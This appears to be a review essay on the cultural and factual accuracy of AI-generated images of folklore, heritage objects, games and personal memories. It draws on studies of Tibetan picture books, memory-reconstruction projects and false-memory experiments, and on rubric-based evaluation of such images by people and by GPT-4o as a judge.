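The hand-drawn version was more faithful. The artists correctly drew the crossed front of Tibetan robes, the stripes of the apron and the black window frames of houses with sloping walls. The generated pictures had robes that closed the wrong way, buildings with features from other ethnic groups, and characters with stereotyped narrow eyes. They also showed chemical dyes instead of the plant dyes used in the traditional craft. On average, people looked at the cultural details in the hand-drawn pictures for 1.2 seconds longer than at those in the generated ones.

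The gaze times are weak evidence of accuracy, since people may also look longer at something odd. The specific errors are much better evidence, because anyone who knows Tibetan clothes can check them. The result is stronger still because these generated pictures had passed a check for cultural recognisability, and an ordinary user would also see the pictures that failed.

One of the generated pictures shows an elephant and a rabbit with human features, which *Can AI See the Unseen?* interprets as an incomplete version of the Four Harmonious Animals. In this well-known Tibetan Buddhist image, an elephant, a monkey, a hare and a bird stand on one another's backs to reach the fruit of a tree. It represents cooperation and respect for elders. With only two animals, the generated picture loses the tower and most of the meaning. However, it may simply show Drolma's animal friends and not be based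 on the traditional image.

The evidence on interest is less clear. The article's summary reports that the generated pictures "elicited greater viewer interest", mainly through their colours, but the results varied by scene. The table shows the leading version for each scene where the article gives a winning score.

| Measure | Generated version ahead | Hand-drawn version ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate appeal | Setting the mood (2.79), preparing materials (3.14) | Exploring the craft (2.92), happy ending (4.08) |
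| Appeal after longer viewing | Climax (3.71), exploring the craft (3.15) | Preparing materials (3.22), family scene (2.18) |

The largest difference in immediate appeal was only 0.43 points. The article is also inconsistent about the scene with the materials, which it elsewhere counts as a win for the hand-drawn version on both measures. Its discussion concludes that the scores don't show that either version is better overall. It makes a fair case for the generated colours, and for a group portrait in which the two versions tied.

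The article has other inconsistencies. It describes the artist as a professional illustrator in one place and the artists as graduate students in another. It says all the participants used AI for more than ten hours a week, but later compares them with novices. The participants, none of them children, came from art, design and computing. The study screened them for their use of AI, not their knowledge of Tibet.

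### Accuracy and interest in children's books

The wrong dyes are probably the worst of the errors, because the book is about dyeing. A child could love the colours on that page and learn something wrong about dyeing from it.

Adults who have seen a Tibetan robe can disregard a mistake in one picture, but a child may have nothing to compare it with. A child who grows up with a wrong picture of an apron may later see a real one. Legendary beings are harder because there is no real Baba Yaga to see, so the first picture could remain the child's standard for years.

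Interest matters too, since a faithful book that nobody reads passes nothing on. But the Tibetan experiment doesn't show that children would prefer the generated version, and even among adults neither version was consistently ahead. Colour is also easier to borrow than accuracy. An illustrator can choose a brighter palette after looking at the generated pages, but the chemical dyes in those pages will remain until someone who knows the craft notices them.

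This suggests that a publisher should check accuracy first and then choose the most appealing of the accurate pictures. The publisher should also check that each character looks the same throughout, because the generated characters changed noticeably from one picture to the next. Such changes would be especially confusing in a book about a legendary being, which a child can recognise only by features that stay the same.

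### Folklore has always changed

One serious objection to calling any picture of a legend wrong is that folktales have no original and every teller changes them. *Wrapped in Anansi's Web* (Lau, Yun and colleagues, 2024) cites the folklorist Barre Toelken, who held that folklore has a side that changes and a side that stays the same. Anansi changed when enslaved people took his stories to the Caribbean, where the spider who outwits the powerful became a symbol of resistance. If that change was legitimate, it isn't obvious why an AI-generated Anansi in unfamiliar clothes should be a mistake.

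Lau and colleagues used AI to change the tale on purpose. In their experiment, 48 people experienced an Anansi story either in virtual reality or as slides with sound. Each format had a fixed version and a personalised one, in which participants could influence the story through an AI-driven character. Personalisation in virtual reality increased engagement and interest in learning about the culture. But two-thirds of the participants had known nothing about African folklore beforehand, so we can't judge from their enthusiasm whether the personalised story was still an Anansi story.

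But storytellers and models change stories for different reasons. Rettberg and Wigers point out that a storyteller has a particular audience in mind, while a language model has only the prompt. The people who retold Anansi in the Caribbean knew the old stories, had reasons to alter them and faced listeners who could object. When a model draws Baba Yaga's hut without its legs, nobody has chosen to remove them. They are probably missing because most cottages in the model's training pictures stand on the ground.

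The changes also differ in their combined effect. A hundred villages that each retell a tale in their own way produce more versions of it, but if people in all of them illustrate it with the same model, the model's defaults make the versions more alike. This second difference seems more important, because it would matter even if every picture were acceptable.

The contrast between people and machines isn't absolute, though. Film studios and printed collections standardised folktales long before image models existed, and a person can use a model much as a teller uses words. If a grandmother rejects nine pictures of a water spirit and keeps the tenth because its hair is wet in the way her mother described, she is still telling the story. Whether someone who knows the tale chose or accepted a change probably matters more than whether a person or a machine made it.

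A researcher could use Toelken's distinction to check pictures of legends by asking several tellers from one district which features are required and which can vary. Baba Yaga's hut would presumably need its legs, so a picture without them would be wrong, while her nose could be any shape. But if a model gave her the same nose in a hundred pictures made with different random seeds, it would be narrowing the tradition, which no single picture could show.

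In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs, and participants suggested that models offer a range of pictures from different cultural settings. For a legend, this could mean four labelled pictures, each based on the telling of a different district. The system would need a record of those tellings, since using four random seeds would probably change only minor details, such as a witch's headscarf.

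## Generated pictures set beside people's own memories

Many people remember the streets, kitchens and games of their childhood and can say whether a picture of them looks right. They can't check a picture of Baba Yaga this way, because nobody has ever met her. Memory is only one standard for a correct picture, but it matters most to people who ask for a scene from their own lives.

Researchers have mostly compared generated pictures with people's memories of streets, temples and courtyards. No study seems to have shown generated pictures of a regional game to the people who used to play it. The only evidence about games is one person's remark about a game from childhood.

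### Correcting a picture of a familiar place

In *I Recall the Past*, He, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people aged 18 to 35, from various parts of China, to make pictures of two heritage sites. One was a site they knew well, such as a temple or city wall in their home town. The other was in Hong Kong, and nearly all of them knew it only from about three photographs and a short description. They could keep generating and repairing pictures until they were satisfied.

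The tool was an older version of Stable Diffusion, and ChatGPT translated the prompts from Chinese into English. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, so the difference between the two tasks matters more here than the errors.

In their pictures of a familiar place, seven people tried to show it as it looks, nine wanted to recreate a moment or feeling from their past, and four used it as the start of something imaginary. Some of their corrections worked. One woman wanted traffic on the road by a Ming-dynasty city wall. She erased the road and asked for "cars", but none appeared. She got some by asking for "cars on the road", but adding a bus to the request produced far too many, so she went back to an earlier version.

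Repeated attempts did not fix other errors. A woman from Shandong wanted to show a temple festival whose main attraction is *tangqiu*, traditional sugar balls. She tried "sugar ball", "gobstopper" and "jawbreaker", but the sweets never looked right. When she added a girl to represent herself, the girl looked Western, and changing the prompt to "Chinese little girl" didn't help. Another woman asked for five soldiers standing beside a monument, and the model kept putting them on top of it.

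These people knew exactly what was wrong but couldn't fix it. They could change the amount of traffic with a prompt, but they couldn't get the right sweet by writing "sugar ball", because the model had probably never learned what it looked like.

People accepted mistakes in the pictures of unfamiliar places because they couldn't recognise them. The woman who had worked on the city wall chose a Hong Kong fruit market. Her picture lacked the market's most typical feature, the old three-dimensional lettering on its rooftop signs, and she didn't notice. She took the market for a poor neighbourhood where a few elderly people sold fruit from stalls, although it is a busy centre for fruit from around the world. Afterwards she said the generated pictures and the photographs might be blending in her mind into "a fusion of memories".

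The counts show the same pattern, but they are small. Four people made major changes to their pictures of the familiar place, and only one did so for the unfamiliar place. Three people made more than twice as many pictures of the familiar place as of the unfamiliar one. He and colleagues attribute this to local knowledge, but people may also have cared more about their home towns. He and colleagues also warn that local people can have misconceptions about places they know well, and recommend checking against real photographs.

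### Chinese streets that look like Chinatown

The woman from Shandong also had trouble with the festival street. She remembered the calm of a temple, but the model made the buildings flashy and colourful, "like something you'd see in a Chinatown". Another participant remembered a clock tower among fairly modern Chinese buildings but kept getting European ones.

Yang, Nah and colleagues (2026), in *From Remembering to Shaping*, found the same problem with a newer model, FLUX.1. Nine pairs of participants used virtual reality to build a street in central Shanghai. They spoke their prompts, and a researcher typed them in. FLUX.1 generated an image of each object, and a second program turned the image into a three-dimensional model that the pair could move, resize and walk around.

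Shanghai's *Haipai* style combines Chinese and Western elements and grew out of more than a century of contact with foreigners. FLUX.1 rendered this mixture badly. One student asked for a building "integrating Chinese and Western styles" with a warm yellow street lamp. The picture had exaggerated upturned roof brackets, lanterns, Chinese garden plants and an overwhelming amount of red. She called it "too Western" and said it looked like a building from the underworld.

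She presumably meant that it showed a Westerner's idea of China. Yang and colleagues call such results "Chinatown" aesthetics. The training pictures may be the cause, but neither study examined them.

The Shanghai study is better evidence about stereotypes than about memory. All 18 participants had lived, worked or studied in the city for at least three years, but only two gave it as their home town, and the student who disliked the lanterns came from Russia. They were also asked to build a street as they imagined it rather than as they remembered it. Some pairs switched to an add-on the researchers had trained on local buildings, and found it gave them a Shanghai look with shorter prompts. Yang and colleagues made the add-on optional and didn't formally compare results with and without it.

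### How close a picture needs to be

Many older people in China move to a big city late in life to live near their children, and their old photographs often get lost on the way. *RemiHaven* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built for them that talks with a person about a memory and then illustrates it with DALL-E 3. Ten Shanghai residents aged 62 to 78 each tried it for 20 to 30 minutes. Nine rated the pictures 4 or 5 out of 5, and the average rating was 4.1. Participants needed an average of 1.8 rounds of changes to get a picture they were happy with.

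Those scores don't show that the pictures were accurate. People judged both how attractive a picture was and how much it resembled their memory, and several didn't expect a close resemblance. One woman said she only needed a picture to remind her of the memory, and that an exact match was unrealistic "after all these years".

In this study, a woman in her early sixties from Jilin, in north-east China, described a traditional game from her home town. When she saw the picture generated from her description, she said, "The picture is nothing like the game we used to play as kids." She thought it looked randomly drawn.

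Zhang and colleagues don't name the game or describe the picture. The model may have substituted a better-known game, missed the key action or put the right game in the wrong place. One complaint about a model since replaced by newer ones can't show how often this happens. The complaint arose even though the program had looked up each user's home town in Baidu Encyclopedia, a Chinese online reference work, to add local details to its prompts. An entry about a town can easily cover its landmarks and leave out children's games.

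A rough likeness was often enough for people while they were reminiscing, but they wanted more accurate pictures for the finished "life storybook", which they could print and give to their families. This is sensible, because the woman from Jilin won't always be there to tell her grandchildren that a picture is wrong.

People can also judge such a picture by whether it feels like their own. In Lin's *Floating and Settling* (2026), 25 Taiwanese adults aged 51 to 75 turned personal memories into picture books with the help of a chatbot. Lin interviewed them on the day of the workshop and again a week later. At first, many blamed themselves when a result was unexpected. Lin argues that these unexpected results made people work out what they wanted and take charge of the book as its authors, and advises designers not to remove all the friction. Lin's subject is authorship rather than accuracy,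 and someone can feel that a picture book is theirs even if it shows the wrong stove in the kitchen.

### Dented pots and polished kitchens

Synthetic Memories is a project that makes pictures of events nobody photographed, or whose photographs have disappeared. Domestic Data Streamers, a design and research studio in Barcelona, began it in 2022. The studio first tested the method on older relatives, then worked with 35 residents of a nursing home and with Bolivian and Korean communities in São Paulo. In 2024 it opened a public office in a Barcelona museum for three months. Abes, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive Synthetic Memories*, describe how an interview becomes a picture:

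1. An interviewer talks with the person for about an hour and helps them choose a memory with clear visual details.
2. A second member of the team, the prompter, turns the description into a prompt and generates several versions.
3. The person says what is wrong. The studio's founder gives the example "Oh, the chair was on that side" in PetaPixel's *This 'Photo' Was Made From an 84-Year-Old Woman's Memory* (2024).
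4. The prompter makes changes until the person recognises the scene. The person receives a printed and a digital copy, and the project keeps one for its archive.

A session usually produces two or three finished pictures. The person decides when a picture is finished, so the archive shows the pictures people accepted but not how many attempts failed.

A person's approval is also weaker evidence of accuracy if their memory is failing. Google's *Exploring AI's creative potential in dementia care* describes Edward, who has Alzheimer's disease and remembered hitchhiking in Spain in a leather jacket. He and the project team refined a picture of this memory until he was satisfied. Google, a partner in the project, presents such pictures as conversation starters, not perfect recreations.

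The studio noticed that the models repeatedly made people's childhoods look neater and prettier than they remembered. Handenawer and Aleikum, in *What “situated” AI looks like in practice*, describe a woman called Maria who learned to ride a bicycle in a Barcelona courtyard. She remembered a rusted gate, faded laundry lines and chipped paint in a sickly green, but the model gave her polished tiles and trimmed hedges. Another woman remembered a dented pot from her mother's kitchen in the 1970s, with a lid that never fitted, but the model showed a shiny stainless steel one. Clothes also appeared ironed, and asking for a "poor kitchen" could produce a romantic hut in warm light.

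These changes alter the period and the family's social class as well as the style. A polished kitchen may suggest that Maria's neighbours had more money than they did, or that they bought their pots thirty years later. Midjourney similarly made the North Bohemian courtyard look like a postcard, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Barcelona.

Domestic Data Streamers has tried two kinds of retraining. In one, described in the second part of *What “situated” AI looks like in practice*, the studio trained small add-ons for Stable Diffusion on four local archives of about 50 images each. The archives covered interiors and exteriors in Barcelona from 1920 to 1940 and from 1960 to 1980. According to the team, clothes, fireplaces and gestures then looked closer to the period, and prompts could be shorter. Hands and the handles of objects were as unreliable as before.

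The later version aimed more broadly to teach the model the wear and irregularity of lived-in places anywhere. The team chose 50 of the project's own generated pictures, spent months revising them and arguing over details, and trained Stable Diffusion on the results. Handenawer and Aleikum report that the new model leaves Maria's gate rusted and her paint green.

The training material they describe as the "visual residue of remembered lives" consisted of generated pictures, not photographs, so the model learned what the team thought a remembered place should look like. That may well be closer to Maria's courtyard than a property advertisement is. But a model that tends to add rust will also add it to the gate of someone whose father painted the gate every spring. Handenawer and Aleikum raise a similar concern about newer models, asking when added imperfections become a stereotype.

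They think the newest models make these mistakes much less often, especially models that reason about the prompt first. They find that Nano Banana adds wear that suits the time and place, while Kling, Seedream and Flux still tend to make pictures look polished. But they say Nano Banana can be too exact. People remember a few separate details, they argue, so a picture that fills in everything else with equal precision no longer resembles a memory. BGR, a technology news site, reported that the people running the project also feared losing OpenAI's older models, whose imperfections they valued.

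All of this comes from the retrained model's makers, who have an interest in its success and give examples instead of counts. Their finding that generated pictures look polished is easy to believe because other people have found it too. Their claim that the retrained model does better needs a blind test, in which people like Maria choose between pictures without knowing which model made them.

### Memory is rebuilt too

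Maria's memory of the courtyard may also have changed since she learned to ride there. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* argues that all remembering, accurate or not, depends on reconstruction. People rebuild a past event from what they have kept, and later information can get mixed in.

A single word can change what people report remembering. *Visual memory* describes a classic experiment in which people watched films of car crashes and then estimated how fast the cars had been going. Estimates averaged 32 miles per hour among those who read that the cars had "contacted" each other and 41 among those who read "smashed". The wording still affected the visual details people reported a week later.

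Suggestion can also produce memories of whole events. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2002), Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults faked photographs of themselves as children on a hot-air balloon ride, though none had ever taken one. Over three interviews, the adults thought about the photograph and tried to recall the ride, using guided exercises to imagine it. Half of them developed a complete or partial memory of the ride.

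The photograph may not have caused the whole effect, because the participants also practised imagining the scene. The table compares the balloon experiment with some that used no doctored photographs. Its figures come from *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of such research.

| False childhood event | Participants | Asked to imagine it? | Some false recollection |
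|---|---|---|---|
| Getting lost in a shopping mall | 24 | No | 25% |
| Spilling punch at a wedding, setting off a shop's sprinklers or being left in a car | 51 | No | 26% |
| Spilling punch at a wedding | 65, in two groups | No, only to think about it | 12% |
| | | Yes | 36% |
| Balloon ride, with a faked photograph | 20 | Yes | 50% |

The experiments differ in their methods and scoring, so the balloon figure isn't strictly comparable with the others. In the third experiment, imagining the event tripled the rate, and this comparison is safer because both groups were in the same experiment. In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Wade found that a written story about a false event led to more false memories than a faked photograph did. A generated picture usually comes with a written description and an effort to imagine the scene.

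Repeatedly trying to remember an event can also increase recall, whether or not the event happened. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* gives interview-by-interview results for the second experiment in the table. Nobody recalled the false event at the first interview, but 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% at the third. Recall of true events rose from 88.7% to 95.1% over the same interviews. Anyone who refines a picture over several rounds is doing something similar to being interviewed repeatedly.

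The rate of false memories also depends on what counts as a memory. In that experiment, 26% of participants had some false recollection, but only 12% had a full false memory. *False Memories and Free Speech* puts the upper bound at about 15% of participants and defends its conclusions against several other memory researchers.

*I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer experiment that used AI, in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups of 50. Everyone first looked at a set of original images and then did an unrelated task. One group then saw the same images again, while the others saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The edited images led to significantly more false recollections. Videos of edited images had the strongest effect. People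 who saw them had 2.05 times as many false recollections as the group that saw the originals again, and were also more confident in those false memories.

Both kinds of experiment show that a convincing picture can change what people say they remember, but neither gives a rate that applies to Maria. The balloon study misled people into thinking the ride had happened, whereas Maria knows that a program made the picture of her courtyard. The AI experiment tested memories of images people had seen shortly before, not memories from childhood. Knowing where a picture came from should offer some protection, but people may forget its origin before they forget the picture.

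### Changing a photograph to fit a feeling

In a study by Wu and colleagues, twelve people in Australia, aged 24 to 54, used a version of FLUX.1 to edit their own photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier. They made 105 edited pictures containing 133 requested changes. Only ten of those changes were mainly meant to bring the photograph closer to the person's memory, while 29 were meant to strengthen its mood.

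One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but the sky in her photograph was overcast, so she added sunshine. Another woman's photograph showed "Happy Birthday" balloons behind her after some letters had fallen off, and she asked the model to tidy them. The model misspelled "Birthday", but she still preferred the new version because she remembered the balloons as they had looked when she first opened the door.

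Wu and colleagues call what these people wanted "felt memory". Participants gave the four changes to the weather an average realism rating of 4.75, on a scale where 3 meant no difference from the original photograph and 5 meant even more realistic. The balloon example is more convincing than the sunshine one, because the balloons may really have been complete when the woman came in, so the edited picture could be right about an earlier moment. The added sunshine expresses the heat but misrepresents the sky, since a day can be both hot and overcast.

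People were much stricter about faces. They rated changes to faces only 2.80 for realism on average, and one woman said an altered face was like "looking at another person". Several Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the model gave them. A model's defaults can therefore alter a real photograph as well as a picture made from a description.

All twelve participants said that editing made them notice new details or associations, often linked to events they had forgotten. But seven noticed that the model had also removed something useful. When one woman asked it to delete a crowd, it also deleted the pier she had used to tell where she was.

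Eight people worried that the edited pictures might change their memories. The same woman had once swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and a photograph showed her in the friend's hat. She had the model replace that hat with her own, which made the picture inaccurate and removed the reason for keeping it. She said the result was so convincing that years later she might forget "the little story about swapping hats".

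### When a wrong picture helps and when it takes over

An inaccurate picture can help people remember when they notice what is wrong or missing. Handenawer and Aleikum describe a participant, Emerund, who asked for a picture of a birthday party and got one with a perfect cake. It reminded her that the real cake had been lopsided because somebody had bumped into the table. In the Shanghai study, one participant generated a picture of a plain breakfast shop, and her partner immediately remembered the big steamer that used to stand at the entrance.

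Talking about the pictures seems to help a great deal. Sara Oscar, writing for the University of Technology Sydney, describes trying to generate a picture of an airport scene in Bangkok in 1974. Her early results were racial stereotypes. She made progress when she paid less attention to the image and more to the discussions it started.

The danger is greater when a person has little memory to set against the picture, as with the Hong Kong fruit market, or when the wrong version is pleasant. One of He and colleagues' participants got a picture of an old shopping arcade with more shops and customers than she remembered. She knew it was wrong, but she liked it because the arcade had once been lively and now felt deserted. In Shanghai, a pair built a narrow street from memory, found it oppressive to walk through and moved the buildings apart. One of them later said, "We wanted a narrow street,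 but now we have an avenue."

These people may not have lost any memories. The woman in the arcade could still say what was different, and the pair in Shanghai chose to widen their street. Yang and colleagues still see a risk that generated content will begin to shape memories instead of representing them. The cases show how a picture can draw attention away from what someone remembers, but not what that person will remember a year later.

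A believable mistake is probably more dangerous than an absurd one. In one experiment in the review of false childhood memories, 15% of participants developed a false memory of getting lost in a mall, but none did of receiving an enema. In another, the rate was 22% for a plausible religious event and 6% for an implausible one. By the same logic, a former Suten player would immediately reject a picture with an elephant in it, but a player who half remembers holding their hands behind their head might find it harder to reject a picture of two children with their hands beside their shoulders. As models improve, more of their errors will be believable.

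When someone reports a new detail after seeing a generated picture, they may have recovered a memory, or the picture may have suggested the detail. The studies of generated pictures can't show how often each happens, because they didn't compare people's memories from before and after seeing the pictures with an independent record. The steamer is quite believable, since Chinese breakfast shops often have one, but that would also make it easy to imagine.

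For games, some of this uncertainty is avoidable. Anyone who plans to show a former player generated pictures should first ask the player to demonstrate the moves, and film the player's hands. Two people who played together can do this separately, to see whether they agree. They can then look at the pictures and say what is wrong, and a few weeks later demonstrate the game again without them. If a player now uses a finger position that appeared only in a picture, the picture has probably changed the memory. If a player adds a rule that no picture showed and the other player independently confirms it, the session has probably helped. The first film is worth keeping in either case, because nobody can record what the players remembered beforehand once they have seen the pictures.

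## Who judges whether a picture is right, and how well machines can do it

Pallanguzhi is a two-player Tamil board game in the mancala family. A player scoops the cowrie shells or seeds out of one pit and drops them one at a time into the next pits. Each player tries to collect the most. When an image model drew the game as checkers, anyone who had played pallanguzhi could have rejected the picture at a glance. Plastic beads in place of shells are easier to miss, and a developer with thousands of pictures to review will probably leave the checking to a program.

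*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* tries to combine the two. People who know an object decide what a correct picture must show, and an AI judge then checks pictures against their list. The researchers chose two objects for each of three communities:

- Tamil Nadu, India: Pallanguzhi and the mridangam, a drum
- Kerala, India: the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat also known as a snake boat
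- Blind and partially sighted people in the UK: the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille

### Eight criteria for a board game

Four people from Tamil Nadu, aged 18 to 34, took part in the online workshop on Pallanguzhi. They looked at 16 generated pictures and imagined that a company wanted to use them in a tourism advertisement. They said whether the company could show each picture, should improve it or should not show it, and explained why. They also searched the web for other versions of the game and discussed which features mattered most.

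The researchers turned these discussions into a rubric, leaving out features that the participants strongly disagreed about or considered minor. Eight criteria remained for Pallanguzhi:

1. The game doesn't resemble another board game, such as Monopoly or tic-tac-toe.
2. The board is symmetrical and has two or three rows of at least five pits.
3. The board is rectangular or fish-shaped.
4. The board is teak.
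5. The pits are round and evenly spaced.
6. The pieces are big enough for players to distribute by hand.
7. Each pit has room for several pieces.
8. The pieces are cowrie shells or tamarind seeds.

A picture passes only if it meets all eight.

People in all three communities judged a pictured object by whether anyone could use it and whether a viewer could mistake it for something else. Participants from Tamil Nadu wanted to see the leather straps along a mridangam because players tune the drum with them, and blind participants imagined holding each cane. Blind participants also rejected canes that looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use.

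Both tests would work for Suten. A judge could check whether two people could play with the fingers in the picture, and whether a viewer could mistake the game for rock-paper-scissors. The Pallanguzhi rubric covers only the equipment, so a picture of two people making an impossible move could meet all eight criteria. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics treat objects in isolation and that scenes need more work.

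Participants also cared about more than accuracy. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary or a braille keyboard, but blind participants preferred pictures showing a braille one, partly because it fits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. The final rubric accepts both keyboards.

### How many pictures passed

For 63% of the workshop pictures, the four Pallanguzhi participants disagreed about whether the picture was acceptable. Across all six objects, participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures. Judgments based on the rubrics matched the majority view on more than 80% of the pictures, but this is weak support for the rubrics because they came from the same people's comments on the same pictures.

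The rubrics also tended to be stricter than the participants. Participants accepted four of the 16 snake-boat pictures, but only one of the 16 passed the rubric. One reason is that the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance. The community might therefore still allow a company to show a picture that fails a rubric.

The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object, ten from each of five models. The person who had led the work on a rubric applied it to the pictures, and so did GPT-4o, the AI judge. The last column of the table shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed with the person.

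| Object | Met every criterion, according to the person | GPT-4o agreed, all pictures | GPT-4o agreed, pictures the person accepted | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 65% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 22% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 76% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | none accepted | 100% |

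GPT-Image-1 produced eight of the nine successful Pallanguzhi pictures, succeeding in 80% of its attempts. DALL-E 3 produced the other one, and FLUX.1 and two versions of Stable Diffusion 3 produced none.

This comparison is not quite fair to the last three models. The researchers gave the two OpenAI models the prompt "A photo of a Pallanguzhi", but the others did so badly with just the name that they were given longer descriptions. Some of their pictures may have failed because the models followed those descriptions. The example for Pallanguzhi specifies "vibrant, colorful seeds or shells", while the rubric requires cowries or tamarind seeds. The example for the saree describes it as "neatly folded" on a table, but the rubric requires visible pleats and drape.

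### What the AI judge got wrong

Agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, but most of the pictures were wrong, so a judge could reach a high figure by rejecting every picture. GPT-4o clearly did better than that only for the guide cane.

For Pallanguzhi, GPT-4o accepted on average about two of the nine pictures that the person had accepted and about four of the 41 that the person had rejected. A picture that GPT-4o accepted was therefore about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

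Most of the wrong rejections were due to the playing pieces. The person found cowries or tamarind seeds in only nine pictures, the same nine that met every other criterion. GPT-4o recognised the correct pieces in only about a quarter of those nine. It was too lenient on other criteria. It approved the size of the pieces in nearly every picture, while the person found them too small in 40%.

The six rubrics have 48 criteria in all. GPT-4o agreed with the person more than 80% of the time on 44% of them, and less than half the time on 10%. Agreement was 98% on whether a cane had white sections, but only 43% on the shape of a snake boat's stern and 39% on whether braille dots formed valid cells. This trouble with shape and arrangement suggests it may also misjudge pictures of hand games, where one finger can change the result.

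An AI judge can fail in at least two ways, according to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies judges that grade written answers about pictures. The judge may misread the picture, or it may read the picture correctly when asked directly but still favour a plausible answer that contradicts it. A developer could check for similar failures here by asking GPT-4o what the pieces on the board are, without mentioning Pallanguzhi. If it identified them as shells, better instructions might help, but if it still called them beads, the developer would need a better vision model.

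GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers didn't try to improve its instructions. Newer judges may well do better, but they would need the same check. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 recent models and found that many overlooked important evidence in the picture or the text, and that irrelevant changes could alter their verdicts.

People can also misapply a rubric, because even a careful one leaves out some of what its makers know. A second researcher, who hadn't dealt with the participants, agreed with the first on 92% of the pictures of Pallanguzhi but only 64% of those of guide canes. The two also often disagreed about whether a saree had "heavy embellishments". The first had heard participants say that a patterned border was fine, but the rubric didn't mention this.

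### What a prompt leaves unsaid

The prompt "A photo of a Pallanguzhi" contains none of the eight criteria. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) calls such unstated requirements implicit expectations and those stated in the prompt explicit expectations. In its example, the prompt asks for a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding. Viewers who know the ceremony also expect a priest and a sacred fire, though neither is in the prompt.

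Nayak and colleagues had GPT-4o write prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries. They kept 983 prompts that most of the local reviewers approved and gave them to four image models, which produced 3,637 pictures. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture. Raters who gave a picture less than full marks for matching the prompt said whether the mistake was in something the prompt stated or something it left unstated.

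Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Of those ratings, 68% mentioned a problem with a stated expectation and 49% a problem with an unstated one, with some mentioning both. About 22% of all ratings therefore reported a problem with an unstated expectation. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mainly about unstated expectations, while about two-thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated ones. These figures include small mistakes as well as complete failures, because a partial match counted as a problem.

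One of the models, Google's Imagen 3, refused 290 of the prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children. A test of children's games could lose more prompts this way, and the scores for the remaining pictures wouldn't show it.

### How alignment scores work

Nayak and colleagues also compared the human ratings with automatic scores, including these four:

- CLIPScore turns the picture and the prompt into two lists of numbers, $e_I$ and $e_T$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

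$$\cos(e_I, e_T) = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert}$$

- TIFA has a language model write questions based on the prompt, such as "Is there a board?" A vision model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt.
- VQAScore asks a vision model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score.
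- VIEScore has a vision model, in this case GPT-4o, grade the picture and explain its grade.

None of these methods looks up the tradition. TIFA mostly checks what the prompt mentions, so it wouldn't detect a missing sacred fire if the prompt didn't mention one. The others can check for unmentioned details only if their models have learned what belongs in the scene.

VIEScore's rank correlation with the human ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt was 0.30. The best automatic score, UnifiedReward, reached 0.31. Two human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with each other, so no automatic score could have done very much better on these ratings. CULTIVate's faithfulness score had a higher correlation, but with ratings of different pictures. CLIPScore did consistently badly.

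VIEScore's explanations were less convincing than its grades. Nayak and colleagues had four language models compare the explanations with the problems people had reported, and the average match was 2.19 out of 5. When GPT-4o received the human raters' guidelines, the match rose to 2.37 and the correlation to 0.32. A developer who reads only the grade could easily miss that a picture was marked down for the wrong reason.

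### Why a stereotype can score well

A scoring model that has learned to associate Iran with minarets may rate an Iranian party with minarets higher than one in a living room, because the minarets are a stronger sign of the country. This follows from how the scores work, but none of these experiments measures how often it happens. The closest evidence comes from the community rubric study, in which the researchers also had GPT-4o write rubrics. Its Pallanguzhi rubric required "traditional or cultural motifs" on or around the board. Its snake boat rubric called for decorations such as colourful flags or cloth, while the people from Kerala had asked for a plain wooden bow. A test based on GPT-4o's criteria would give points for decoration that the community's rubric omits or even rules out.

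GPT-4o's rubric for the Kasavu saree was much better and largely matched the community's. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which is useless to a blind person and not typical of the device.

In CulturalFrames, pictures that raters flagged as stereotyped tended to get lower overall scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). A scoring program trained on people's overall ratings may therefore penalize stereotypes only slightly.

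### Three measures built for culture

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) introduced CULTDIFF, a test that covers 50 buildings, 50 garments and 50 foods from each of ten countries. Three people per country compared pictures from three models with real photographs. South Korea, the United States, Britain and Mexico usually ranked in the upper half for similarity, and Ethiopia and Azerbaijan usually in the lower half. China often ranked near the bottom even though the paper had classed it as overrepresented, so the amount of available material doesn't fully explain the rankings.

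They then used the ratings to train CULTDIFF-S, a program that measures how similar two pictures are. It turns each picture into a list of numbers and learns to place matching pictures close together and mismatched ones far apart. Each pair has a weight, $w$. If $d$ is the distance between the two pictures and $m$ is the minimum distance the program should keep between mismatched ones, the penalty for the pair is

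$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} w\,d^2 & \text{if the pictures match} \\ w\,\max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training reduces the average penalty. A generated picture counts as matching a real one if people rated the two at least 3 out of 5 for similarity on average, and pairs with higher ratings get more weight.

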